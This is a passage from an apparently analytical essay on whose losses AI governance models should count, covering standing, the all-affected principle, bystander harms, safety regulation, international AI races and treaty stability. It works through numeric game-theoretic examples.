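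Zerbe (1991), in *Does benefit cost analysis stand alone?*, ties standing to legal rights and, where the law is unclear, recommends that the analyst publish separate calculations. Dobes objects that two answers leave a decision-maker no wiser. That seems too harsh for a model of AI governance, because its reader often wants to know whether the advice depends on who is counted. If both calculations favour the same rule, the choice of whom to count doesn't affect that decision.

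Legal rights are a poor guide to who should count when the law itself is at fault. The worst such case, slavery, appears in Zerbe's later paper. While slavery was legal, ending it meant a loss to the owners, and Zerbe thinks the sum needed to compensate American owners was very large. If that sum exceeded what others would pay for emancipation, the analysis could favour emancipation only by counting the slaves' own losses, and whether to count them was the point in dispute. Zerbe leaves the matter to ethics. AI raises a milder form of the problem, since the law in many places has not yet settled what a displaced illustrator or the brother with the exposed genes can claim. A modeller who waits for the law to grant them standing gives them a weight of zero in the meantime.

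### A say for everyone affected

Standing determines whose losses are counted. Political philosophers ask a related question about who should have power over a decision. One well-known answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) explains its appeal. People without a say are subject to forces over which they have little or no control. Services Australia was in that position for nearly three months without knowing it.

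The principle is hard to apply because, as the philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007, the people a decision actually affects depend on which option wins, which depends on who votes. We therefore cannot use the result to pick the voters. Goodin concluded that the principle must include everyone whom any available option might affect, which comes close to giving everybody a vote on everything. Claude's scan of 9,000 targets shows how quickly this group grows. One company suffered a break-in, but beforehand it could have been any of the 9,000, or anyone else with a poorly protected system.

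*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this wide reading is the only coherent one, but treats it as an objection to the principle. Philosophers had wanted a rule for setting the boundaries of a decision-making group, and a rule that includes nearly everyone can't serve that purpose.

A simple fix is to count only people whose stake exceeds some threshold. Warren speaks of decisions that "significantly" affect one's life, a standard that would exclude the owners of most of the 9,000 targets. But a threshold treats people just below it as if they had no stake, so the model can leave out a harm spread thinly over millions.

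The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed instead that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend a strict version, in which the weight of a person's vote depends only on how much the decision affects their interests, and not on their influence over other decisions. Under this version, a hospital that lost to a company in twenty earlier decisions would get no extra weight in the next one, and the company would keep its full weight.

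If both companies move from careful to hasty development, each gains 2 and the hospital loses 10. Hasty development wins by two to one if each party has one vote, but loses if votes are in proportion to stakes, because the hospital then holds 10 of the 14 votes. When there are two options and everyone votes for their own interest, proportional votes on each side add up to the gains or losses on that side, so the option with the higher unweighted total always wins. Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes then leads to the same choice as giving them all standing with equal weight.

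Weighting votes by stake answers much of the worry about including everyone, because people with tiny stakes get tiny votes. Suppose that the break-in cost its victim $900,000 and that each of the 9,000 targets was equally likely to be hit. Each target's expected stake before the break-in was $100, so including them all does not harm the result.

Giving people a say in proportion to their stakes shares the weaknesses of adding up gains and losses. Enough customers who each gain a little can outvote a hospital that loses a great deal, unless the rules also limit what anyone may lose. Somebody also has to measure the stakes. A has forecast its profits and knows how much it gains from haste, while a hospital that has not yet suffered an attack may have no idea how much it stands to lose. The unborn cannot vote, though Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, denies that this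 is a defect, arguing that we cannot affect people several generations away.

### Could an AI system have standing?

Whittington and MacRae included "nonhuman entities" among the problems of standing long before anyone had to consider whether AI systems should have it. In their framework, the case for standing depends on whether an entity has meaningful preferences or, failing that, a welfare that an analyst could count. A game model can't help to establish either for an AI system. A modeller may give an AI agent a payoff for capturing a hidden file because this predicts that it will keep attacking, but that doesn't show whether the agent is better off for succeeding.

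If AI systems also counted, and each running copy had a small positive welfare and equal weight, a company could raise total welfare by starting more copies. With enough copies, the gain could outweigh any loss to the hospital. Anyone who thinks AI systems may have welfare could run the model with and without them, as Zerbe suggests for unclear rights, but would need to state how they count copies.

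### Choosing from the list

To decide whether adding a group will improve a model, it helps to ask how large the group's stake is, whether a player already bears part of that stake, and whether the sum already includes it in another form. The table applies these questions to the groups above.

| Group | Size of the stake | What a player may already bear | What a modeller might count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
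| Owners of systems that agents enter | Large for a few, a small risk for many | Damage to the developer's reputation; any compensation | The owner's full loss and the compensation for it |
| People with records in those systems | Unclear until the owner finds the breach | Little, unless they can sue | A stolen record and the fraud that follows from it |
| Households near data centres | Small for each, large together | Grid costs that the data centre must pay | Higher bills and the grid upgrades those bills fund |
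| Workers whom AI replaces | Old pay minus what they can earn elsewhere | Sales that employers lose when local pay falls | Lost pay and the purchases it would have funded |
| Creators whose work trains models | Lost income | Licence fees, where developers pay them | The fee as income and as a smaller loss |
| People whom others' data describe | Often unknown, even to them | Almost nothing | A loss of privacy and the higher price it leads to |

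Modellers can judge whether a group's stake is large enough to matter by comparing its total with the break-even value, the stake at which the advice reverses. In the hospital example, this was 2 per hasty release, or $200 million. If a million households each paid $27 more a month because of one release, their combined loss would pass that point in the eighth month, although no single household would have lost much. A group can be left out without harm if its highest plausible loss is well below the break-even value, provided that the combined loss of all the groups left out is also below it.

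An act that harms one person may also benefit another. Porat and Posner (2014), in *Offsetting Benefits*, reason that if the harm is 100 and the benefit is 80, the social cost is 20. So if an AI system costs a translator 100 in income and saves her clients 80, the net loss should be 20. The translator still loses 100, which matters to a modeller who wants to limit what any one person can lose.

When a player already bears part of a loss, only the rest is external. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio rule that makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less. Suppose a data centre reserves 100 units and uses 60. If it paid only for what it used, other customers might have to cover the remaining 40. Under the rule they cover at most 15, so a modeller who still counts 40 as external will recommend too strict a policy.

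Double counting is easiest when money changes hands. Suppose A causes the hospital a loss of 5 and must pay it 5 in compensation. A loses 5, the hospital is back where it started, and the total loss is 5. If A pays a tax of 5 instead, A and the hospital each lose 5 and the treasury gains 5, so the total loss is again 5. A modeller who adds the hospital but forgets the treasury will report a total loss of 10.

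Whether to count sympathy is less clear-cut. *Valuing Foreign Lives and Settlements* criticises American analyses for leaving out even the losses that Americans themselves feel when climate change harms foreigners. Some economists reply that adding such concern to the victims' own losses counts the harm twice, but Zerbe's 2023 paper rejects that objection. Much depends on why sympathy appears in A's payoff. If A's managers would pay to spare the hospital because its loss distresses them, their distress is arguably a further loss. If the modeller included a share of the hospital's loss only to predict what A will do, that share should be left out when the losses are added up.

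## Adding people who are harmed but make no choice

To count a group that makes no choice, a modeller includes the group's loss in the welfare function. The modeller identifies the act that causes the harm, multiplies the harm per act by the number of acts, and subtracts the result from the players' total. This subtraction does not change the model's prediction of what the players will do.

Often nobody knows how large the harm is. It is then easier to work backwards to the break-even value:

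break-even harm = players' joint gain from the harmful option ÷ number of extra harmful acts

For companies A and B this is 4 ÷ 2, or 2 per hasty release. A reader who doesn't know whether the harm to outsiders from a hasty release is 5 or 50 can still say that it is more than 2.

### Unsafe systems that users like

Alalawi and colleagues study a game among users, creators and regulators. Suppose a user in this game gains 4 from a safe system and 80% as much, or 3.2, from an unsafe one. Also suppose safe development costs a creator 2, four times the figure in the paper's simulations.

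Users still gain from unsafe systems, so they all adopt them, while regulators do nothing and creators build unsafely. If every creator switched to safe development, each adoption would give the user 0.8 more and the creator 2 less, a combined loss of 1.2. A planner who counts only the players' payoffs therefore prefers unsafe systems.

Now suppose each adoption of an unsafe system also harms bystanders by an amount h. Safe development has the higher total when h is above 1.2, but the players behave as before.

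The break-even harm is the cost of safety minus what safety is worth to the user. With the safety cost of 0.5 used in the simulations, it would be −0.3, so the players would be better off with safe systems even without counting the harm to bystanders.

The figure of 1.2 assumes that safe development happens without enforcement, which the model rules out. A more useful break-even value compares unsafe adoption with an outcome a government could achieve. The next table calculates this value, using the simulations' value of 4 for a creator's gain from each adoption. It leaves out the regulator's funding because whoever pays it loses what the regulator gains.

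| Alternative to unsafe adoption | Players' total | Break-even harm per adoption |
|---|---|---|
| (Unsafe adoption itself) | 7.2 | |
| Safe development, no enforcement needed | 6 | 1.2 |
| Safe development, enforcement costs 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Safe development, enforcement costs 5 | 1 | 6.2 |
| Nobody adopts | 0 | 7.2 |

If bystanders lose 3 per adoption, enforcement is worth funding if it costs 0.5 but not if it costs 5, and a ban on the technology would cost more than it saves. Counting the regulator's funding of 4 as a pure gain would raise the bystander loss at which a ban breaks even to 11.2, making a ban look worse than it is.

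Enforcement also has to be strong enough to change creators' behaviour. A creator would not spend 2 on safety to avoid the simulated fine of 1.5, even if every regulator imposed it.

Paying regulators for each offender they catch only partly protects bystanders, because enforcement and unsafe development can then rise and fall in an endless cycle. Over a full cycle, the average reward must equal the cost of enforcing, or the share of regulators who enforce would drift up or down. In the paper's example, enforcing costs 0.5 and catching an offender brings a net 1.5, so on average a third of creators are offenders and bystanders still bear a third of the harm. A net reward of 5 would cut this to a tenth, but a government that considers only the players has little reason to pay that much.

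### When users' caution helps bystanders

Users sometimes protect bystanders without meaning to. An AI driving system that brakes too late endangers both the passenger and the pedestrian. If the system is so dangerous that the passenger would be better off without it, nobody buys it, and the pedestrian is safe from it too.

If software that screens tenants for a landlord wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten, the landlord takes the next one and loses almost nothing, while the rejected family may go without a home. The landlord's caution therefore does not help the family.

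This limits the remedy that works best in the paper, in which users look up the regulator's record before adopting. In that version of the game, users can adopt after checking or never adopt, but they cannot adopt without checking. With the numbers above, a user who skipped the check would gain 3.2 from an unsafe system under a lax regulator, and a user who checked would gain nothing. Checking benefits users only when unsafe systems harm them, so they need some other reason to check when the harm falls on other people.

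### How safe a product should be

In the first example the creator had only two options, so any harm below 1.2 left the advice unchanged. In the fine-tuning game of Laufer and colleagues, safety can take any value, so even a small stake for outsiders changes the best level of safety.

With the same numbers as before, the final safety level y is 0.5 without any rule, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The cheapest way to reach a given y is for each firm to add half of it, which gives

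joint profit = y − y²/2

This is highest at y = 1, as before. Now suppose that each unit of safety is also worth k to outsiders. The total becomes

total = (1 + k) × y − y²/2

and the best level is 1 + k. Near y = 1 the firms lose very little from a slightly stricter rule. Raising the floor from 1 to 1.2 costs them only 0.02 together, so it is worthwhile if outsiders value a unit of safety at more than 0.1.

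Laufer and colleagues suggest that firms may voluntarily ask for regulation. In this example, the firms would ask for a floor of 1. They would also prefer any floor between 0.5 and 1.5 to having no rule, if it divides the work evenly. A floor of 1.5, which is best for everyone when k is 0.5, leaves them with 0.1875 each, the same as they earn without a rule. When k is larger, the best floor leaves them worse off than having no rule, so they have reason to oppose it.

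At k = 1 the best level is 2, and the firms break even. Any higher floor would make them lose money and quit. A regulator that cannot pay the firms therefore has to stop at 2, however much outsiders value safety.

Whether quitting helps or harms outsiders depends on what k measures. If the product benefits them, as a screening tool does when it catches infections before they spread, a floor of 2.1 would deprive them of everything they would have gained from a floor of 2. But if the product harms them and safety work only reduces the harm, they are better off when the firms quit.

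### When not building is best

Modelling a harmful product requires one more number, H, which is what outsiders lose from a version with no safety work. At safety level y, they lose H − k × y. If nobody builds the product, outsiders lose nothing and the firms earn nothing. The table sets k at 0.5 and compares two values of H.

| Outcome | Safety | Firms' joint profit | Outsiders' loss if H = 1 | Total if H = 1 | Total if H = 1.2 |
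|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | −0.375 | −0.575 |
| Floor that suits the firms best | 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.200 |
| Floor with the highest total | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.075 |
| Strictest floor the firms accept | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.200 |
| Not built | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If H is 1, the product is worth having at a safety level of 1.5, even though some harm remains. If H is 1.2, every version that the firms would build does more harm than good. The break-even value is H = 1.125, or (1 + k)²/2 in general. If customers gain more from the product than they pay for it, that gain also counts and raises the break-even value.

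k determines how safe the product should be if it is built, and H determines whether it should be built at all. Surveys or court awards that show how much people value a slightly safer product can be used to estimate only k. A modeller who includes k but omits H will always find some safety level at which the total is positive, and so can never conclude that a product should not exist.

### Safer products that sell more

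Holding k constant also assumes that making a product safer does not change how many people use it. Tsoy drops this assumption and finds that counting people's injuries can lower the best level of spending on safety.

In Tsoy's model, several firms build products on one provider's AI model. Accidents cost the firms money, and safety training makes accidents rarer. The main welfare measure adds the firms' and the provider's profits to the benefit consumers get from the products, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. An appendix includes this harm, minus whatever the firms' fines already cover, to avoid counting it twice. Consumers choose what to buy, but their demand in the model ignores the harm, so for this loss they are in the same position as bystanders.

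Safety training then reduces the harm each unit does, but it also makes accidents less costly to the firms, so they produce more. Some harm per unit remains however much the firms spend. Suppose, with invented numbers, that firms sell 100 units and each does 12 points of harm, 10 of which no training can remove. Further training removes 1 point and raises sales to 110 units, so total harm rises from 1,200 to 1,210. If training could have removed 5 points with the same rise in sales, total harm would have fallen to 770.

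Tsoy's formula shows that the second effect is stronger, so counting the harm lowers the best investment, when one ratio exceeds another. The first ratio is the harm per unit that training can never remove, divided by the gap between the highest price anyone would pay and the cost of a unit made with a perfectly trained model. The second is the harm to consumers that training can remove, divided by the costs it can remove for firms. For example, if the unremovable harm is 0.05 and the gap is 0.5, the first ratio is 0.1. Counting consumers then justifies more safety training only if training can remove more than a tenth as much harm from them as it removes in costs from firms.

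This does not mean that safety work is bad for consumers. In Tsoy's calculation the planner controls only investment, and the firms decide how much to sell, so the planner can reduce sales only by spending less on safety. If the planner could also limit sales directly, it would not have to make each unit more dangerous to reduce the number sold. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, such as unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

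A model that includes bystanders should make the harm to them depend on how much the product is used as well as on its quality. A safer delivery drone that makes ten times as many flights may injure more pedestrians than the drone it replaced.

### Breaches that spread beyond the firm

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) examines the same question of scale for a firm that uses AI. The firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment raises output but gives attackers more ways in. The firms in the paper give more capable systems access to more data and more authority to act, faster than their controls can keep up, so a breach involving a better system does more damage.

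In the paper's model, outsiders such as customers and business partners lose e times as much as the firm in a breach. The values of e are illustrative. The paper scales the firm's own losses in each sector by the average cost of a data breach there, which in 2024 was $3.48 million in retail and $9.77 million in healthcare. A firm that faced no cyber risk would deploy 4 units of AI in every sector.

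| Sector | e | Deployment the firm chooses | Best for everyone, if a planner also sets defence spending | Best for everyone, if a regulator can only limit deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.3 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Industrial | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | 1.0 | 1.84 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns differ because the firm considers only its own losses when it chooses its defences. A regulator that cannot change those defences has to compensate by cutting deployment further, and in financial services the best level of deployment falls by half.

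The firm and the planner can also react to better AI in opposite ways. When AI capability in the model rises from 1.5 to 2, a financial firm expands its deployment from 1.76 to 1.84. A planner who counts harm to outsiders and sets both choices would cut deployment from 0.63 to 0.53, because the extra damage to outsiders outweighs the extra output.

The zero for healthcare rests on an assumed e of 1.5. But if a regulator can only limit deployment, zero is best whenever outsiders lose at least half as much as the firm, so the conclusion would hold at a much lower e.

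The result that zero deployment is best might not hold if outsiders' gains were counted. The paper includes what outsiders lose in a breach but not what patients gain from better diagnosis or shorter queues. If patients gained more than 2 from each unit of deployment, some deployment would again be best. For comparison, the firm gains about 4 from the first unit before any security costs.

### Whether people spare bystanders of their own accord

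Even without a rule, a developer might hold back out of concern for strangers, but the first example shows how much concern that could take. Suppose each adoption of an unsafe system harms bystanders by 1.5. Safety is then worth 2.3 in all, 0.8 to the user and 1.5 to bystanders, and it costs the developer 2. A developer who felt the bystanders' whole loss as its own would still cut corners, because it would save 2 and feel a loss of only 1.5. To choose safety, it would also have to care about its users.

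In *Give Everybody a Voice!*, Engel and Rockenbach (2014) tested in the laboratory how much people hold back. They formed groups of four actors and three bystanders, and everyone began each round with 20 tokens. An actor could put 0, 10 or 20 tokens into a common fund, which paid each of the four actors 0.4 tokens for every token in it. Each token contributed therefore cost the contributor 0.6 on balance but brought the other three actors 1.2 between them. Bystanders could do nothing. Depending on the version of the game, each bystander lost 0.2 tokens for every token in the fund, gained 0.2, or was unaffected.

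After ten rounds, the actors' contributions did not differ significantly between the three versions. Actors who harmed bystanders cooperated with one another about as much as actors who did not. With nine groups per version, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

All seven people then voted on how much the actors should contribute in ten further rounds. They voted before a new draw assigned them to be actors or bystanders, and the actors did not have to follow the result. When the fund harmed bystanders, contributions fell by about 2.7 tokens per actor, which reduced each bystander's loss by about 2.2 tokens a round. When the fund did not affect bystanders, contributions rose by about 3.1 tokens per actor.

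It is hard to tell which part of the procedure caused the drop. Participants got a vote, each voter had a three-in-seven chance of becoming a bystander, and some of the new actors had just spent ten rounds as bystanders. Restarting does not explain the drop, since restarts usually raise contributions in such games.

The experiment also sets the bystanders' losses equal to the actors' joint gains, so the total for all seven people is 140 tokens whatever the actors do. Engel and Rockenbach did this to rule out concern for the total as a motive. The experiment therefore cannot show whether actors would hold back when the harm is several times their gain, as it was for the hospital.

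The version in which the fund helped bystanders suggests that actors cared about their relative position as well as about harm. People voted for high contributions, but the actors then largely ignored the vote, mostly because the bystanders would have ended up richer than the actors without contributing anything. In *We Are Not Alone*, Engel and Rockenbach (2009) had found that, whether the fund helps or harms bystanders, actors contribute less whenever they risk falling behind them. A modeller who attributes restraint to concern for victims may therefore predict too much restraint when the victims are better off than the players, as a wealthy foreign rival might be.

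Buyers and sellers in a market show more concern for third parties. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or pay more to make it without the harm. In Switzerland, many firms and consumers kept avoiding the harmful product, and the harmless one sold at a higher price. Harmful products were significantly more common when they ran the experiment in China (Bartling, Weber and Yao, 2014, a working paper of the same study). In both countries, consumers in the market showed less concern than people who faced a similar choice alone. When Bartling, Valero and Weber raised consumers' incomes in a later laboratory market, the share of responsible purchases also rose.

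In these results, how much people cared about bystanders varied with country, income and whether they were choosing in a market, so a modeller can't take a single value from them. It is safer to solve the model twice, once with no concern for bystanders and once with a generous amount, and see whether the advice changes.

Customers' concern for outsiders changes little in the fine-tuning game. Suppose outsiders value each unit of safety at 0.5, and customers care enough to pay the firms that full amount on top of the usual price. Without a rule, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which is only half the best level of 1.5, because each firm still collects only half of the revenue.

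## Adding countries outside the race

A government can step in on behalf of a hospital harmed by software released too hastily, but a country harmed by another country's AI programme has no regulator to turn to, because no government has authority over states. Game models of the international race usually leave such countries out and include only two players, in most cases the United States and China.

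### Two states and a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a superpower would find it in its own interest to stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every economically relevant field. Each of two states either pauses or races. A state that pauses works as safely as possible and may still get there first. A state that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. Four quantities decide what the states do:

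- The capability gap is how far the frontrunner leads the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. If the rival wins safely, the loser still gets 1 − W.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, compares a catastrophe with a safe win, which is worth 1.
- Technological uncertainty is how easily luck can overturn a lead.

Write s for a state's own safety level and s′ for its rival's, each 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. A state's payoff is then

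P(it wins) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(rival wins) × [s′ × (1 − W) − (1 − s′) × C]

In this example, two states are evenly matched, W is 1 and uncertainty is 0.1, the lower of the two levels that Roussel and colleagues plot. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, its chance rises to 82%. The table gives one state's payoffs.

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | Both race | It pauses, rival races |
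|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race. Roussel and colleagues call this world Preemption. When C is 3, each state does best by matching the other, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. They call this world Trust because the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does, and they call this world Safe Harmony. With these numbers, Preemption changes to Trust at a C of about 1.6, and Trust changes to Safe Harmony at about 8.9.

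The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when one side is more capable than the other. For example, if C is 2 and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time on equal terms, the frontrunner pauses regardless of what the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it.

When W is lower, losing matters less, so a pause is easier to sustain. In the evenly matched case, lowering W to 0.7 reduces the first switching point from 1.6 to 0.8.

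Roussel and colleagues call C a "public cost" because losing control would hurt both the developer and its rival. Their introduction also mentions harm to large parts of humanity, present and future, but the formula counts C only against the two states. They justify having two players by the concentration of computing power and talent. That is a good reason to leave other countries out when predicting what happens, but not when judging whether the outcome is good. They suggest adding players in later work, but only states that could build superintelligence, so a country that could only suffer from it would still be missing.

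Leaving out other countries doesn't affect the paper's main argument, which is about what serves each state. Including them wouldn't change a planner's choice in this model either. Racing never raises the two states' combined payoff, because it only shifts the odds of winning between them and adds a risk. A planner who counted only those two states would therefore want both to pause, and counting everyone else would strengthen the case for pausing. Other countries could change that choice only if racing brought a benefit that pausing would not, such as faster growth.

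### A state's share of the world's stake

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a total loss of 100 worldwide, of which 4 would fall on one state. Racing adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, which raises the expected loss by 2 for the world and 0.08 for the state. If racing brings the state a gain between 0.08 and 2, the state does better by racing but the world as a whole does worse.

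This can happen even if the state is neither reckless nor hostile. It can estimate the danger perfectly and still ignore 96% of it. An agreement between two such states helps only a little. Together they hold 8 and bear a loss of 0.16, so they would still agree to race for any joint gain above that.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, separate these two standards. They define the case for racing in terms of national self-interest and argue that racing fails even by that test, which they think also undermines the moral case for it. The inference from self-interest to morality holds when most of the danger falls abroad and most of the gains stay at home. But if a government estimates its own gain at 1 and so rejects their conclusion about self-interest, the moral objection still stands, because the world loses 1 on balance.

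Outsiders may also share the gains, for instance through cheaper medicines. The next table varies the gains and keeps the added risk the same.

| Racing state's gain | Others' gain | Racing state's net result | Others' net result | World's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.92 | −1.92 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.92 | −1.42 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +0.92 | −0.42 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | +0.92 | +1.08 | +2.00 |
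| 0.05 | 3 | −0.03 | +1.08 | +1.05 |

In the third row, a planner who weighs everyone equally approves of racing even though the other countries lose from it. The racing state could compensate them for their loss of 0.42 and still come out ahead, but nothing in the game makes it do so. In the last row, racing would benefit the world, but the state holds back because almost all the benefit would go to others.

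The state misjudges when to race only because its share of the gains differs from its share of the losses. A state that received 4% of the gains and bore 4% of the losses would race exactly when the world gained from it. If it received half of the gains but still bore 4% of the losses, it would race whenever the total gain was above 0.16.

Some of a state's gain may also be a loss to other countries. If a state gains 1, and 0.6 of that is business or influence taken from a rival, the world gains only 0.4. A modeller should enter the rival's loss of 0.6, or the model will overstate the benefits of the race.

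### What the United States did with carbon

Governments have already had to choose whether to count the harm from greenhouse gases nationally or worldwide. The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in money, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to judge regulations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) traces how successive administrations changed whose harm the estimate included.

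| Years | Losses counted | Value of one ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | The whole world's | $50 for emissions in 2030 |
| 2017–2021 | Those inside the United States | $1 to $8 in a 2019 power-plant rule |
| 2021–2025 | The whole world's | $89 for emissions in 2030, then $140 to $380 |
| Since 2025 | Those inside the United States, unless a law requires more | None |

These figures also differ in their discount rates, the yearly rates at which analysts mark down later losses. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, holds the rate at 3% to isolate the effect of counting only domestic harm. At that rate, a ton emitted in 2020 cost $50 if the count covered the world and $7 if it covered only the United States. A rule that cut emissions at $20 a ton would therefore pass a cost-benefit test only under the global count.

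Supporters of a global figure argue that damage abroad also harms Americans, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the United States does. Opponents want federal analysis to serve Americans and doubt that other countries would fully reciprocate.

A country that cuts emissions at a loss can recover that loss if enough others follow. Suppose ten countries each lose 5 from every ton emitted, and cutting a ton costs 20. If each counts only its own losses, none will cut. If each cuts one ton, each pays 20 and gains 50. A country that cuts one ton alone pays 20 and gains 5, so it recovers the remaining 15 only if its example leads others to cut three more tons. The same calculation applies to a state that spends on AI safety hoping its rival will follow.

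In May 2025 Clark (2025), then acting head of the White House's regulatory office, told agencies to consider only domestic effects unless a law required otherwise. He went further by telling them not to put a money value on emissions, even where courts made them estimate the quantity. He expected cases that needed such a value to be "few to none". That June the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed repealing limits on power-plant emissions, and its analysis gave no figure for climate damage (Chemnick 2025, *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*). On 14 September 2026 the EPA repealed most of those limits and proposed to remove the rest. It estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion (EPA 2026).

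Leaving out the figure omits Americans' own losses as well as everyone else's. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* examines an earlier repeal, which ended limits on vehicle emissions. The EPA had said that repeal would leave Americans up to $1 trillion better off by 2050. The research institute's economists put climate damage back in, counted fuel savings over a vehicle's whole life instead of its first two and a half years, and found a loss of at least $700 billion from cars and other light vehicles. Both corrections contribute to the reversal, so it doesn't measure the effect of climate damage alone.

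Clark's stated reason was that the uncertainties are too great. In the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates agrees that nobody can put a meaningful price on the damage but rejects Clark's conclusion. Governments work to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without pricing a nuclear war. Britain dropped the social cost of carbon in 2009 and now values emission cuts by the cost of meeting its climate targets.

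The cost of an AI catastrophe is also hard to estimate. A modeller without a credible figure can still report the break-even value or set a limit on the risk.

### Lives in poorer countries

Once a model counts people abroad, it needs a value for what they lose. The Biden administration's estimate of climate damage added up what each person would pay to avoid it. The philosopher Paul Kelleher, whom the Center on Global Energy Policy cites, objects that this undervalues people with little money, because they can't pay much.

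Suppose people in two countries would each give up 1% of a year's income to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Where income is $80,000, each would pay $800, so preventing one death is worth $8 million. Where income is $4,000, the same reasoning gives $400,000. Now suppose an AI developer has time to fix only one of two flaws. One would kill 10 people in the rich country and the other would kill 100 in the poor country. The first fix is worth $80 million and the second $40 million, so a planner who compares these totals would choose the first, saving 10 people instead of 100.

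Distributional weighting corrects for this by converting money into well-being. If a dollar matters 20 times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income, the second fix is worth $800 million and the planner saves the 100. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that economists disagree about whether to use such weights and how to set them. The Biden administration pointed out that weighting climate damage would be inconsistent with the rest of a regulation's cost-benefit analysis.

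When the loss is human life, a modeller can avoid much of this dispute by counting people directly. The choice between counting people and counting output also determines each state's share of the world's loss. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but about a quarter of its economic output, so its share of a world loss of 2 is 0.08 if the model counts lives and about 0.5 if it counts output.

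### Why treaties stay small

If each state ignores most of the harm it does, the obvious remedy is a treaty. Economists who study environmental agreements ask whether countries would join one and stay in it when nobody can force them to. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research. The usual test is whether a treaty is internally stable, meaning no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable, meaning no outsider would gain by joining.

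A small example shows how demanding the test is. Ten identical countries each decide how much safety work to do. Each unit is worth 1 to every country, and a country that does q units loses q²/2. A country acting alone does 1 unit. Treaty members choose the amount that is best for them as a group, so each member of a three-country treaty does 3 units. If one leaves, the treaty continues with the remaining members.

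| Treaty members | Total units of work | Each member gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

Without a treaty each country gets 9.5, and a treaty of all ten would give each more than five times that. But a country that left the treaty would get 81.5, because the other nine would still do 9 units each. In this example the largest stable treaty has three members, even if there are a hundred countries.

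Carraro and Siniscalco reached this kind of result in 1993, and Scott Barrett did in 1994. According to the review by Grabisch and colleagues, the stable number of members in these models is typically two or three, and later work with a common form of costs and benefits found at most four. Models with unequal countries can produce larger treaties, but mainly by adding members that contribute little.

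The result depends on what a country expects to happen after it leaves. Other economists assume that any departure destroys the agreement. In the table, a country leaving the treaty of ten would then fall from 50 to 9.5, so nobody would leave. The gloomier assumption, that the remaining countries carry on, fits experience better, at least for climate. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement, and both agreements continued.

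Grabisch and colleagues give an example in which four countries pollute but only three are harmed by the pollution. The unharmed country never joins an agreement that others have started, since it would bear the expense of cutting its pollution and get nothing back. Without a penalty for leaving, no agreement of more than two countries lasts. An agreement of all four can hold if leaving brings a penalty, such as a damaged reputation, of at least 1.42, which is what the unharmed country would gain by leaving. Even then, all four come together only if the unharmed country starts the agreement, which happens 19% of the time in the example. A state convinced that its own AI will never get out of control is in much the same position as the unharmed country.

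### When most countries are only victims

Nearly every country emits carbon, but only a few can build the most advanced AI. A treaty among two or three countries could therefore cover most of the dangerous activity, so it is less discouraging that stable treaties are small. But the members would still consider only their own losses.

The effect appears if only two of the ten countries in the example run AI programmes and only those two can do safety work.

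| | Units of work by each racer | Each racer gets | Each of the eight others gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 19 |
| Treaty between the racers | 2 | 2 | 4 | 36 |
| Best for all ten | 10 | −30 | 20 | 100 |

The racers' treaty is stable because a racer that left it would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1.5. The treaty also doubles the payoffs of the other eight countries. But under it the racers do only a fifth of the work that would be best for everyone, and they have no reason to do more.

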